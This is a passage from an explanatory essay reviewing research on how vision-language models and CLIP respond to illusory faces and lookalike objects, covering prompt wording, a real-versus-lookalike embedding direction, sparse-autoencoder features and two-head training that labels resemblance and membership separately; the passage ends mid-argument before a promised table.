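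### A person in a patch of grey

When asked for a short description instead of a category, Qwen2-VL also described a person in each of 20 plain patches, for example "a person standing in a room with a white wall". LLaVA-1.5 usually described a coloured wall, and SmolVLM a solid colour.

When the researchers sent Qwen2-VL the question without an image, it still answered "human", even when they moved "human" to the end of the list. It also described the missing image in the same words it had used for the plain patches. The answer must therefore have come from the wording of the question and what the model had learned in training.

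Larger models also describe pictures they haven't been given. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a test in which models received questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no X-ray attached. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, all the frontier models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. This failure differs slightly from reporting a person in a grey patch, because the question itself implies that there is an X-ray.

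*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes an explanation for such answers. Training data never include questions with the image missing, so models don't learn how to respond without one. If the question alone is usually enough to predict the answer, a model that ignores the image will also have almost as low a loss as one that uses it. More training on the same kind of data would therefore not fix the problem.

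### Changing the question changes the answer

The text-generating models were tested with three prompts, one of which defined the categories as kinds of face. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL answered "human" with the other two.

| Model and wording | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11.0 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
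| LLaVA-1.5, face-like patterns | 96.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL, names only | 8.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, face-like patterns | 80.5 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 100 |

Given only the category names, both models classified about one in ten illusory faces as human. This may be because the word "human" alone suggests a question about what the object is, and an outlet isn't a human. Defining the category as "a human face" makes the question about what the object looks like. A model that could answer both questions should change its answer when the definition changes, much as the adult in Asplin's study did when the interviewer asked more about the altered tarsier.

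LLaVA-1.5's results partly fit this explanation, because its "human" answers became common and selective only when the categories were kinds of face. But when the prompt mentioned face-like patterns, it answered "human" for every plain patch. A wider definition of "human" could justify more "human" answers for outlets, but not for a patch with no pattern. The hint in the prompt probably caused those answers. SmolVLM's results hardly changed, with 4.0% to 6.0% "human" answers for illusory faces under all three wordings.

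CLIP depends on the wording in a different way. It always returns the best match among the texts it receives, even if none fits well, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything a picture could match. CLIP therefore has to assign a shuffled face to one of the four kinds of face. A classifier has the same problem when the correct label is missing from its list.

Chen and colleagues replaced each CLIP text with four others, so that "other" included descriptions such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". The smaller CLIP model then classified 36.2% of illusory faces as human, compared with 22.0% of shuffled ones and none of the plain patches. The larger model also became selective for illusory faces over all three controls.

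That result is hard to interpret because the new texts for "human" also described a human-like face illusion and a face-like pattern in objects. The change could have raised the score for illusory faces even if the models had become no better at distinguishing them from real ones. The improvement also didn't extend to every way of removing a face. When the researchers scrambled the pictures by a method that leaves no tile edges, the larger model classified 58% of them as human, compared with 35.5% of the intact illusory faces.

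### Human by default

Even LLaVA-1.5, which did respond to the faces, classified many of them differently than people did. Of the faces in the full dataset that annotators saw as animal, it classified 44.6% as human. Chen and colleagues think this is because models learn the word "face" from captions, where it usually means a human face. In the larger CLIP model, the text embedding of "a face" has a cosine similarity of 0.915 to "a human face" and 0.869 to "an animal face". This is consistent with their explanation, but the comparison involves only text, so it can't show why a model gives a particular answer to a picture.

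The annotations are also uncertain. Whether a face in a tree looks more like a person or a monster is partly a matter of taste. Hamilton and colleagues thank one person for hundreds of hours of annotation, so the labels may largely reflect her judgment. This uncertainty matters much more for the claim that models misread the faces than for the comparisons with controls, because a plain patch has no face to label.

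The test's main limitation in separating resemblance from membership is that it only asked the models what kind of face they had been given. LLaVA-1.5 might call an outlet's face human and still correctly name the object as an outlet if asked. The test would need a second question, about the object or about whether the face is real, to show whether a model can give both answers. The test also used small, older models. LLaVA-1.5 has seven billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM have about two billion each.

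### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published test of this kind on the frontier models of 2026, but researchers have tested some recent models on other pictures that mislead people. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and odd images, such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.2%. On the odd images, the figures were 87.5% and about 44%.

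These scores don't measure pareidolia, and some of the questions can be answered without a picture. GPT-4 Turbo got 88% of the questions about motion illusions right without seeing any images, perhaps because the right answer is usually that nothing is moving. A plain-patch control like Chen and colleagues' would help identify such questions.

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave models from the LLaVA family a set of visual anagrams and the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. The models usually reported only one reading, and changes to the picture or the prompt affected which one. People also tend to report one animal at a time. But the duck and the rabbit are alternative readings of the same lines, whereas an outlet can look like a face and still be an outlet, so a model that reports only one of those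 leaves something out.

Another problem with testing current models on well-known pictures is that the models may have memorized the answers. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions correctly in every trial but never correctly named a little-known one. FacesInThings may be easy to memorize too, because the researchers collected its pictures from the web by searching for phrases about illusory faces. New photographs would be safer, especially when models are asked both what the object is and what its face looks like.

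## A direction in CLIP that separates real things from lookalikes

In the tests of illusory faces, models had to identify what kind of face they were given, but not whether it was real. Researchers can easily test CLIP on this distinction with two captions, one describing a real dog and the other something that only looks like a dog. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) tested such pairs of captions on many kinds of lookalike, then found that CLIP's image embeddings separate real things from lookalikes better than the captions do.

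### Two captions for each picture

Cohen and colleagues collected roughly 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes in a dataset called RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"). It covers twelve kinds of animal, from cats to scorpions, plus bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. The lookalikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and examples of pareidolia. The researchers varied colour, material and lighting within categories, for example by including alligator statues in several colours, so that no single colour would distinguish lookalikes from real things.

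For each category they wrote a "real" caption and a "lookalike" caption, and labeled each picture with whichever caption had the higher cosine similarity to it. The best pair, "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog" (with the category name in place of "dog"), was right for 81% of pictures. Always answering "lookalike" would be right for about 58%, the share of lookalikes in the dataset.

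Accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the captions. When the researchers replaced the first caption with just the word "dog", accuracy fell to 58%. When they kept the first caption and changed the second to "A photo of a dog pareidolia", it was 59%. So CLIP can tell many lookalikes from real things, but only when it is given certain captions.

### Averaging the differences

The second method starts from the pictures instead of the captions. For each category k, Cohen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the lookalikes and of the real things, and subtracted one average from the other:

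d_k = (average lookalike in k) − (average real thing in k)

In the version of CLIP they used, ViT-B/32, each average is a list of 512 numbers. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the two groups have in common. If the real snakes and the snake lookalikes were equally likely to be lying in grass, for example, the grass would mostly cancel out.

The researchers wanted a direction that would work for categories it had not been built from. To test category k, they therefore averaged the differences for all the other categories:

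D_k = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ d_i, for every category i except k

Here K is the number of categories. This leave-one-out average is the real/lookalike direction. The table shows the calculation for three categories, using invented embeddings with two numbers each.

| Category | Average real thing | Average lookalike | Difference | Leave-one-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 1) | (1.5, −1) |
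| Snake | (2, 3) | (4, 2) | (2, −1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Car | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

The direction for cars comes only from dogs and snakes. It is (2, 0), the average of (2, 1) for dogs and (2, −1) for snakes. A real car with the embedding (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to this direction, and a toy car with the embedding (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8. Any threshold between these values separates them. The method works here because lookalikes have a larger first number than real things in every category. The second number goes up for dog lookalikes and down for snake lookalikes, so it cancels out in the average.

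With the averages taken from 830 of the RoLA pictures, the best threshold was 0.22 and accuracy was 87.8%. This method is in effect a simple linear probe, and the leave-one-out average makes the test fairly demanding, because the probe for snakes is built without any pictures of snakes. Lookalikes must therefore have something in common across quite different categories.

### Combining the captions with the direction

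Cohen and colleagues also moved the captions' embeddings along the direction. If p is the embedding of a caption, the shifted version is

p′ = (1 − α) p ± α D_k

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. With a pair of captions, they added the direction to the lookalike caption and subtracted it from the real one. If e is the picture's embedding, the score for "lookalike" minus the score for "real" is then

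(1 − α) e · (p_lookalike − p_real) + 2α e · D_k

The first term is the original comparison between captions and the second is the score from the direction, so the method is a weighted sum of the two. (This treats similarity as a plain dot product, as the paper's summary of the methods does.)

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "lookalike" | about 58% |
| One caption for a real thing, with a threshold | up to 69% |
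| Best pair of captions | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Same pair of captions, shifted | 89% |
| One caption, shifted | about 95% |

The single shifted caption did best with α at about 0.75, which gives most of the weight to the direction. The caption's contribution is unclear. The formula for this method moves a real caption towards the lookalikes, while the formula for pairs moves it away from them, and the paper doesn't explain why.

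These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers report classification results for the best threshold and step size (α) and don't describe a separate set of pictures for choosing them. Choosing one threshold on hundreds of pictures can't explain a rise from 58% to 88%. The 95% figure is more of a concern, because it required choosing a caption, a threshold and a step size. The α for the best pair of captions is 0.4 in one table and 0.04 in another, with the same accuracies, so one of them is apparently a misprint.

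The comparison with captions also favours the direction, because the direction uses hundreds of labelled pictures and the captions use none. Some of the improvement from shifting may come from correcting a bias in the captions. For the pair "A photo of a real dog" and "dog pareidolia", for instance, shifting raised accuracy from 61% to 94%. If CLIP had been giving one of those captions higher scores for nearly every picture, adding a constant to the other's scores could have fixed many of the errors. A higher bias similarly let Hinton and colleagues' small network recognise the 3s it had never seen. The direction can act partly as such a constant, since its best threshold was 0.22, not zero. A fairer test would keep the captions unchanged and use the labelled pictures to choose the best threshold for the difference between their scores.

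### Searching for real things

The direction can also change which pictures a search returns. Cohen and colleagues used captions to search Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and took the five pictures whose embeddings were most similar to each caption's. They then shifted each caption's embedding along the direction, using a step size chosen on separate validation data, and searched again. Five online workers judged whether each picture showed a real member of the category, a lookalike or something else.

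| Search text (with "dog" as the example) | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a real dog | 66% | 83% |
| A photo of a dog | 54% | 86% |
| dog | 23% | 78% |
| An image of an object that looks like a dog | 46% | 60% |
| An artificial dog | 46% | 53% |
| An image of a dog look-alike | 37% | 72% |
| A photo of a dog pareidolia | 18% | 38% |

The first three rows give the share of real things and the other four the share of lookalikes. Every search improved, including the ones left out of this table. With the shift, all the searches for real things reached at least 78%, so the exact wording mattered much less.

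The searches for real things have stated margins of error of about four or five points, roughly what 340 to 400 independent judgments would give. But the judgments cover only 80 pictures, five for each of 16 categories. The calculation probably treats five opinions about the same picture as independent, so the real uncertainty could be about twice as large. The gains for real things are still larger than that uncertainty, but the gain for "An artificial dog" might be due to chance.

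A direction that comes from images may still work when added to a text embedding, even though CLIP keeps image and text embeddings in separate regions. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that almost all the features they extracted from such models were active for images or for texts, but rarely for both. Many of those features, however, lay almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts, so they could still carry meaning from one to the other. Both averages in d_k also come from images, so subtracting one from the other cancels out whatever marks an embedding as an image's.

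### What happens after a large shift

In another test, the researchers took pictures returned by a search and shifted their embeddings in steps of 0.01, recording each time the most similar picture in the collection changed. When they shifted lookalikes towards "real", the most similar picture showed a real thing in about half of cases after one change and in nearly all after three. In a few cases it fell outside the category, which happened more often with very large shifts. The workers disagreed most about similar animals, as when a search for pigs returned a warthog or a search for cats returned a cheetah.

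Adding enough of even a direction unrelated to category would eventually take a picture out of its category. Suppose that a dog's embedding and the direction have the same length and are at right angles. Adding ten times the direction gives an embedding whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.10. Nearly everything in the new embedding comes from the direction, whether the picture started as a dog or a car. So a picture leaving its category after a large shift doesn't show that the direction mixes reality with category. It matters more whether a lookalike becomes real before it leaves its category, and most did in this test.

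Still, the shift can't serve as a scale of how real something is, because moving a dog's embedding further towards "real" doesn't keep making it represent a more real dog. Anyone using the direction to search has to choose how far to shift, and the right distance may differ between categories.

### The same spider as an animal and a sculpture

Cohen and colleagues also fed shifted image embeddings to a program that writes captions from them. One picture first got a caption about a spider's web. As they added more of the direction, the caption became "A spider made from a piece of paper" and then "Handmade sculpture of a spider". Subtracting the direction from the same embedding produced "A close-up of a jumping spider". The caption for a picture of a cat described a ceramic cat after three steps towards "lookalike".

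This is good evidence that the captioning program responds to the direction, but not that its captions became more accurate. The researchers could make the program describe the same picture as a sculpture or a living spider by choosing which way to move along the direction. To correct a caption, someone would first have to know whether the spider was real. The paper gives only four examples and no count of how often shifting works.

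The direction may include what things are made of and where people photograph them, as well as whether they are real. The captions at the lookalike end mention paper, sculpture and ceramics. In another example, a chameleon began as a "3d rendering" on a white background and became a species on a branch after one step towards "real".

### Reality or medium

Three of the four kinds of lookalike in RoLA are made by people to depict an animal or object, so a program could get most of the dataset right by detecting paint, pencil lines, plastic and stone. Varying the colour of the alligator statues prevents the program from relying on one colour, but it could still rely on features that statues share.

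CLIP captures the medium of a picture. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a test that used CLIP to score pictures for many attributes. Compared with ordinary ImageNet pictures, the renditions in ImageNet-R scored higher for "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed", and a collection of sketches scored higher for "colorless" and "gray". In *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026), ten versions of an image generator produced pictures from the same prompt. In a two-dimensional plot of the pictures' CLIP embeddings, the anime-style ones were reasonably well separated from the rest, but the plot is only rough evidence because each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

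Captions are one likely source of this information. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained their own CLIP models on photographs, paintings, clip art and several kinds of drawing. When half the captions for the non-photographic pictures named the medium, the model placed one very simple style of drawing apart from everything else, but those drawings were closer to the other pictures when none of the captions did. Online captions for pictures of toy dogs or pencil drawings of dogs often include "toy" or "drawing", so CLIP's ordinary training would reward it for keeping such pictures apart from photographs of real dogs.

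This explanation makes the RoLA results less surprising, but they are still useful. Someone searching for photographs of living snakes would be glad to exclude the rubber ones, whatever the basis. The explanation matters more for the claim that CLIP represents the difference between looking like something and being it.

Pareidolia is the best test of that claim. A photograph of the dog-shaped cloud is an ordinary photograph of a natural thing, with no brushstrokes or plastic. The cloud should score much like a real dog if the direction mainly tracks medium, and like a toy dog if it tracks something closer to whether the thing is a dog.

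RoLA contains pareidolia, but Cohen and colleagues report no separate accuracy for it, and the overall figure doesn't show how well the methods handle it. If one in ten of the 700 lookalikes were a case of pareidolia, a program that got all 70 of them wrong and everything else right would still be correct for 1,130 of 1,200 pictures, or 94%. The method with the highest reported accuracy could therefore have failed on every case of pareidolia.

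Searches using the three captions that contain the word "pareidolia" found few lookalikes before the shift, and afterwards still found them only 38% to 51% of the time. This may be due more to the word, which is probably rare in captions, than to the direction. A cleaner test would build the direction from toys, statues and drawings alone, and apply it to photographs of clouds, tree trunks and rocks that look like animals. It should also include ordinary clouds and rocks. If those got the same scores as the animal-shaped ones, the direction would be detecting an absence of animals.

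### A lookalike cow and a real mug

Even a direction that handled clouds correctly would have another limitation, because whether something is a lookalike depends on which category it is being compared with. The cow-shaped mug in Bracci and colleagues' experiment is a lookalike cow but a real mug.

The direction alone gives a picture one score. The leave-one-out averages for "cow" and "mug" would differ slightly because each leaves out a different category, but they would include nearly all the same categories. If the cow mug scored above the threshold, the program would probably call it a lookalike in both cases, which would be right for "cow" but wrong for "mug".

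Shifted captions could in principle do better, since they name the category. The first term in the weighted sum is different for "cow" and "mug", and only the second is nearly the same. But as α grows, the second term counts for more, and the method moves towards giving the same answer for every category. The direction's high accuracy on RoLA doesn't reveal this problem, because each picture is tested against a single category. Testing every lookalike against two categories (cow and mug, or dog and cloud) would show whether the method detects category membership or only recognises things that people have made to look like something else.

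### Taking the embedding apart

Researchers can also find out what the direction contains by tracing it to the parts of CLIP that produce it. CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, and each of its layers contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the picture. Each layer adds its output to the running total from earlier layers, so the final embedding is a sum of contributions.

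Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured these contributions. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed when they replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with averages over many pictures. Those last four layers contain 64 heads in the version they studied most closely. The contributions are in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so the researchers could describe each head in words.

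Their method, TEXTSPAN, takes a head's contributions to many pictures and a pool of about 3,500 sentences. It finds the sentence whose embedding accounts for the most variation between the pictures, removes that variation, and repeats the search on the rest. For one head, the top sentences included "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", which suggests the head deals with shape. Others seemed to deal with colours, animals, locations or the number of objects. When each head was reduced to 60 such descriptions and everything else was replaced by averages, CLIP still classified 72.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.3% normally.

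The researchers then tested whether these descriptions predicted what the heads did. They used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies the waterbirds on land. Replacing the contributions of the location heads with averages raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to at most 57.7% in five attempts. Two other versions of CLIP improved less, by about 12 and 6 points.

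The same approach would work on the real/lookalike direction. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the difference between lookalikes and real things also splits into one part per head. If most of the difference came from heads for texture and colour, that would support the view that the direction tracks medium. A large contribution from the location heads would suggest that it tracks backgrounds. Cohen and colleagues did not try this.

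The labels might not give a clear answer, however. The top five sentences for the "texture" head include artwork in pointillist style and artwork with a woven basket design, so this head could respond to texture, artistic medium or both. Gandelsman and colleagues also point out that some heads have no clear role, and that their analysis ignores indirect effects, in which one layer changes what a later layer does. Model size may matter too. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the method to six models and finds the larger ones generally easier to interpret. Cohen and colleagues used one of the smaller versions of CLIP.

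### Features for crashes and feathers

A sparse autoencoder splits embeddings in a different way. It is a small network trained to rebuild an embedding x from a few items on a long list of learned directions:

x ≈ b + Σ_j f_j n_j

Here b is a constant, each n_j is a direction and f_j is its strength in the picture. Training keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and guess its meaning from the pictures in which it is strongest. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method that builds embeddings from a list of already named concepts, in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*.

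Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, extracted 24,576 features from CLIP. One was active for photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes, so it responds to what a picture depicts, regardless of medium. A similar feature for dogs, active for living dogs, toy dogs and drawings of dogs, would roughly measure resemblance to a dog. Combined with a feature for the medium, it could distinguish a drawn dog from a living one, but distinguishing the dog-shaped cloud from a living dog would again require something more.

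The closest feature that Stevens and colleagues found in DINOv2, which trains without text, did not respond reliably to all the crashes. They suggest that captions help CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same thing. Kempf and colleagues' results show that the training pictures matter too. When they added other media to a training set of mostly photographs, the most important features for pictures in different media overlapped more, by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches.

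However, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features remained useful when classifiers that had learned ImageNet categories from them were tested on sketches and artistic renditions. A network may therefore recognise a sketched dog from a combination of features even if it has no single feature for dogs in every medium.

Features for rare things may also be unreliable. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. When they matched the 4,096 features from different runs as closely as they could, the average similarity was 0.16, where 1 means identical. For the 512 most heavily used features, it was 0.92. Animal-shaped clouds are rare in most collections, so a researcher who finds a feature for them should check that it appears again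 in a second run.

### Reading a feature and changing it

As with linear probes, finding a feature that is active for crashes doesn't show that it affects the network's output. Researchers test this by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a feature that seemed to respond to blue feathers, the label for a picture of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. That is much better evidence that the feature affects the label than a list of pictures with blue feathers would have been.

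Many features fail this kind of test. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied the version of CLIP that Cohen and colleagues used. They set one feature at a time to a high value and measured how much this changed CLIP's choice among thousands of words. In a late layer, only 1,322 of 12,000 features, or 11%, had an effect above their threshold. About 100 of those could push CLIP almost entirely towards one word, and a "dragon" feature strongly favoured "dragon". Some of the other 89% may work only in combination, and others may stand for things that the list of words didn't include.

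Features in CLIP can also affect a chatbot that uses CLIP to process pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing one feature in CLIP's encoder could make LLaVA mention a concept or leave it out, with no change to the language model. As with the spider that became a sculpture, this shows that changing the feature can affect the output, but not how much the feature affects ordinary answers.

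The real/lookalike direction has passed the first kind of test, since adding it changes captions and search results. Removing it would be more informative. If u is the direction scaled to a length of one, then

e′ = e − (e · u) u

is the picture's embedding with that direction taken out and everything at right angles to it left alone. Cohen and colleagues could then repeat their first experiment, in which the best pair of captions was right for 81% of pictures. If accuracy fell to around 58%, CLIP's comparison with the captions would depend largely on the direction. If it stayed near 81%, the captions would be using other information to distinguish real things from lookalikes.

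## Training on lookalikes and labelling both properties

Cohen and colleagues found the real/lookalike direction in a network that OpenAI had trained for other purposes. A more direct approach is to add lookalikes to the training pictures and label them. The effect depends on whether the label describes what a thing looks like or what it is.

### Labelling a cow mug as an animal

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, trained networks with both kinds of label. They wanted to explain why the human visual system groups a cow-shaped mug with cows while ordinary classifiers group it with mugs. They took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, replaced its 1,000 outputs with two, and retrained only its last two layers. The new training pictures showed animals, ordinary objects and zoomorphic objects, which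 are objects made to look like animals, such as a butterfly-shaped rattle. One copy of the network learned to class zoomorphic objects with animals, and another learned to class them with ordinary objects.

The researchers then gave each network 99 new pictures, 33 of each kind, including the 27 from the original cow-mug study. They calculated the distance between two pictures as one minus the correlation between the network's outputs for them, then divided each distance by the average for all pairs. A result below 1 means the network's outputs for the two pictures were more alike than those for an average pair.

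| Network | Zoomorphic objects to animals | Zoomorphic objects to ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Zoomorphic objects labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Zoomorphic objects labelled as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |

Both kinds of training moved the zoomorphic objects in the intended direction, but neither worked on every new picture. When a network has only two outputs, its outputs for two pictures correlate at either 1 or −1, so the distances depend only on how often it put two pictures in different classes. If it classified all the real animals and ordinary objects correctly, each zoomorphic object in the object class would be in a different class from every animal, and each one in the animal class would be in a different class from every ordinary object. For the first retrained network, the share in the object class would then be 0.53/(0.53 + 1.47), or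 about 27%, with the rest in the animal class. By the same calculation, the second would have put about 82% in the object class.

The original network's distances come from 1,000 outputs and can take any value, so they aren't fully comparable with these. However, Duyck and colleagues found the same trends, with smaller effects, in the layer before the output and in VGG, another CNN.

I find it more interesting that retraining only the last two layers was enough. The earlier layers didn't change, so they must already have contained whatever the network used to group most of the new zoomorphic objects with animals. This supports the idea that an ordinary classifier can register animal features on a mug even when a similarity analysis of its output shows no sign of them. However, the zoomorphic training pictures came from a Google search, while the ordinary objects came from an older collection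 called Caltech-256, so the network might have relied partly on differences in photographic style between the two sources.

The animal labels also made the network's distances more like those in the human brain. In the front part of the region that groups cow mugs with cows, the correlation was 0.18 for this network, 0.11 for the one with object labels and 0.08 for the original. These correlations are small, but the difference was consistent across the 16 people whose scans the researchers used.

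### Other kinds of training

People differ from AlexNet in many ways, any of which might explain why they group zoomorphic objects with animals. Duyck and colleagues tested several of these differences using networks with no special training on zoomorphic objects.

| Training or design | Zoomorphic objects to animals | Zoomorphic objects to ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Animals against objects | 1.62 | 0.38 |
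| Faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Ecoset | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent AlexNet | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The first network learned to separate animals from objects without seeing any zoomorphic objects. It ended up almost the same as the network trained to label them as objects (1.70 and 0.37), so the explicit labels added very little. Training on human and animal faces and bodies had a similar effect.

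Training on Stylized ImageNet, the collection of repainted photographs, had raised AlexNet's share of shape-based answers from about 43% to about 73%, but the retrained network's distances hardly differed from the original's. That makes sense if much of a cow mug's outline is still that of a mug. Training on Ecoset, whose 565 categories are concrete and common in everyday language, made no real difference either.

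The recurrent network was AlexNet with added feedback connections, which predicted the activity of earlier layers from later ones and corrected the errors over several steps. It did not group zoomorphic objects with animals. This fits the scalp recordings of people looking at cow mugs, which suggested that the grouping does not depend on slow feedback.

CLIP was the only exception, since it placed zoomorphic objects equally far from both groups on average. This might mean that it represented both what each object looked like and what it was, or that it placed some objects near the animals and others near the mugs. Duyck and colleagues also tried a captioning program built on CLIP. It described the cow mug fairly accurately as a coffee cup with a cow on it. For seven of the nine objects from the cow-mug study, the caption mentioned both an animal and an object, but only four captions indicated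 that the object was made to look like an animal, and one of the others described a large owl sitting on a table.

Duyck and colleagues conclude that a network must learn from zoomorphic objects themselves before it groups them with animals. They think human development may work similarly, because infants often meet toy animals before real ones, though they accept that evolution could have produced the same tendency. The experiment shows that this training is sufficient, which isn't surprising because the labels required the grouping. It is weaker evidence that the training is necessary, because the researchers tested most of the alternatives one at a time on a network design from 2012, and a combination might work. However, they report that an independent team, which runs a competition for models of the brain, found that a varied set of networks also grouped the lookalikes with objects.

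### One label for three kinds of thing

Neither of the networks trained on zoomorphic objects could indicate both what a cow mug looks like and what it is. A cow looks like an animal and is one, a cow mug looks like an animal but isn't one, and a plain mug neither looks like an animal nor is one. A yes-or-no output has only two values, so at least two of these three must get the same answer. The network learns to treat the cow mug like a cow if its label is "animal", or like a plain mug if its label is "object". More training can't fix this, because even a network that learned either task perfectly would give two of the three the same answer.

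A third class for zoomorphic objects would separate them, but it wouldn't identify which animal the mug resembles. Giving each combination of appearance and identity its own class would be impractical, because 1,000 categories make a million combinations, such as "looks like a snake and is a shoe", and hardly any of them would have training pictures. Predicting appearance and identity separately would need only 2,000 outputs.

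### Two heads for the snake-like shoe

The obvious way to get two answers is to train one network with two output heads, one for resemblance and one for membership. Both read the same embedding h, but each has its own weights and constants. For label k, the scores are

looks_k = sigmoid(r_k · h + b_k)

is_k = sigmoid(m_k · h + c_k)

Training then minimises the sum of the two heads' errors:

loss = loss_looks + λ loss_is

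Here λ is the weight on mistakes about membership, and each part is the usual loss for sigmoid scores. Bracci and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner whether a picture showed a living animal and whether it looked like an animal. The same two questions could serve as instructions for labellers.

For the long patterned shoe in the grass, suppose the embedding contains just two numbers, one for a long patterned body and one for shoe parts such as laces and a sole. Suppose also that, for the label "snake", the resemblance head has weights (1, 0), the membership head has weights (1, −2), and both have a constant of −2.

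| Picture | Embedding | Looks like a snake | Is a snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real snake | (4, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Snake-like shoe | (4, 3) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary shoe | (0, 3) | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

The shoe's correct answers for "snake" are yes for looks and no for membership. With λ set to 1, its loss is 0.13 + 0.02, or 0.15. If the membership head had used the same weights as the resemblance head, it would have given the shoe the same score, 0.88, and the membership part of the loss would have been 2.13. Training would then have lowered the membership head's weight for shoe parts and left the resemblance head's weights mostly unchanged.

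The two heads use the same features but weight them differently. This works only if the embedding contains the shoe parts. If the earlier layers had lost the laces and sole, the shoe and the snake would both be (4, 0) and no membership head could separate them. The summed loss also helps when the builders use it to train those layers, because reducing the membership error then favours keeping the laces.

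Resemblance labels can also be fractions. If 80 of 100 people say the shoe looks like a snake, its target for snake resemblance can be 0.8. Unlike the soft labels of CIFAR-10H, this number would not mix resemblance with doubt about what the thing is, as long as the question was clearly about looks.

It is uncertain how well such training would transfer to new kinds of lookalike. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It describes fine-tuning two vision-language models on pictures where a misleading cue tends to produce the wrong answer. As the training set included more types of misleading cue, the models became more accurate on types they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. A network trained on many snake-like shoes might similarly start to reject real snakes, so its builders would need to test it on both.

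### Drawings that already have a label

Collecting two labels for every picture is expensive, but Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures, already comes close for drawings because it labels objects by class and flags depictions. According to *Overview of Open Images V6*, 1.9 million of the pictures have boxes around objects, with 16 million boxes across 600 classes, most of them drawn by hand by professional annotators. The documentation page *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships* lists a flag called IsDepiction, which is 1 if the object is a depiction, such as a cartoon or drawing, and "not a real physical instance", 0 if it isn't, and −1 if the answer is unknown.

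These flags could easily be turned into targets for two heads. A box with the class "dog" would always count as looking like a dog. It would count as being a dog if the flag was 0 and as not being one if the flag was 1. If the flag was −1, training would skip the membership part of the loss.

The flag would be most useful for telling photographed dogs from drawn ones. A network could probably learn that difference from lines, flat colours and paper, so the network might mostly track the medium, as CLIP's real/lookalike direction may do. Depth maps could provide similar supervision, since most drawings are flat. Neither would help much with the dog-shaped cloud, which annotators probably wouldn't put in a box marked "dog". The definition is also unclear about toys and statues, because a plush dog is a physical thing but not a real dog. A flag of 1 doesn't identify the object, so the membership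 head would learn that it isn't a dog but not that it is a mug.

### Why ordinary photographs are not enough

Two heads are no use if every training picture gives them the same answer, as nearly all ordinary photographs would.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let a be 1 if a thing looks like a dog and −1 if it doesn't, and let m be 1 if it is a dog and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that a network has worked out both numbers and computes its score for "dog" as

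s = w_a a + w_m m

If a equals m in every training picture, then s = (w_a + w_m) a, so the training pictures can determine only the sum of the weights. But the dog-shaped cloud has a = 1 and m = −1, so its score is w_a − w_m. The table shows three pairs of weights with the same sum.

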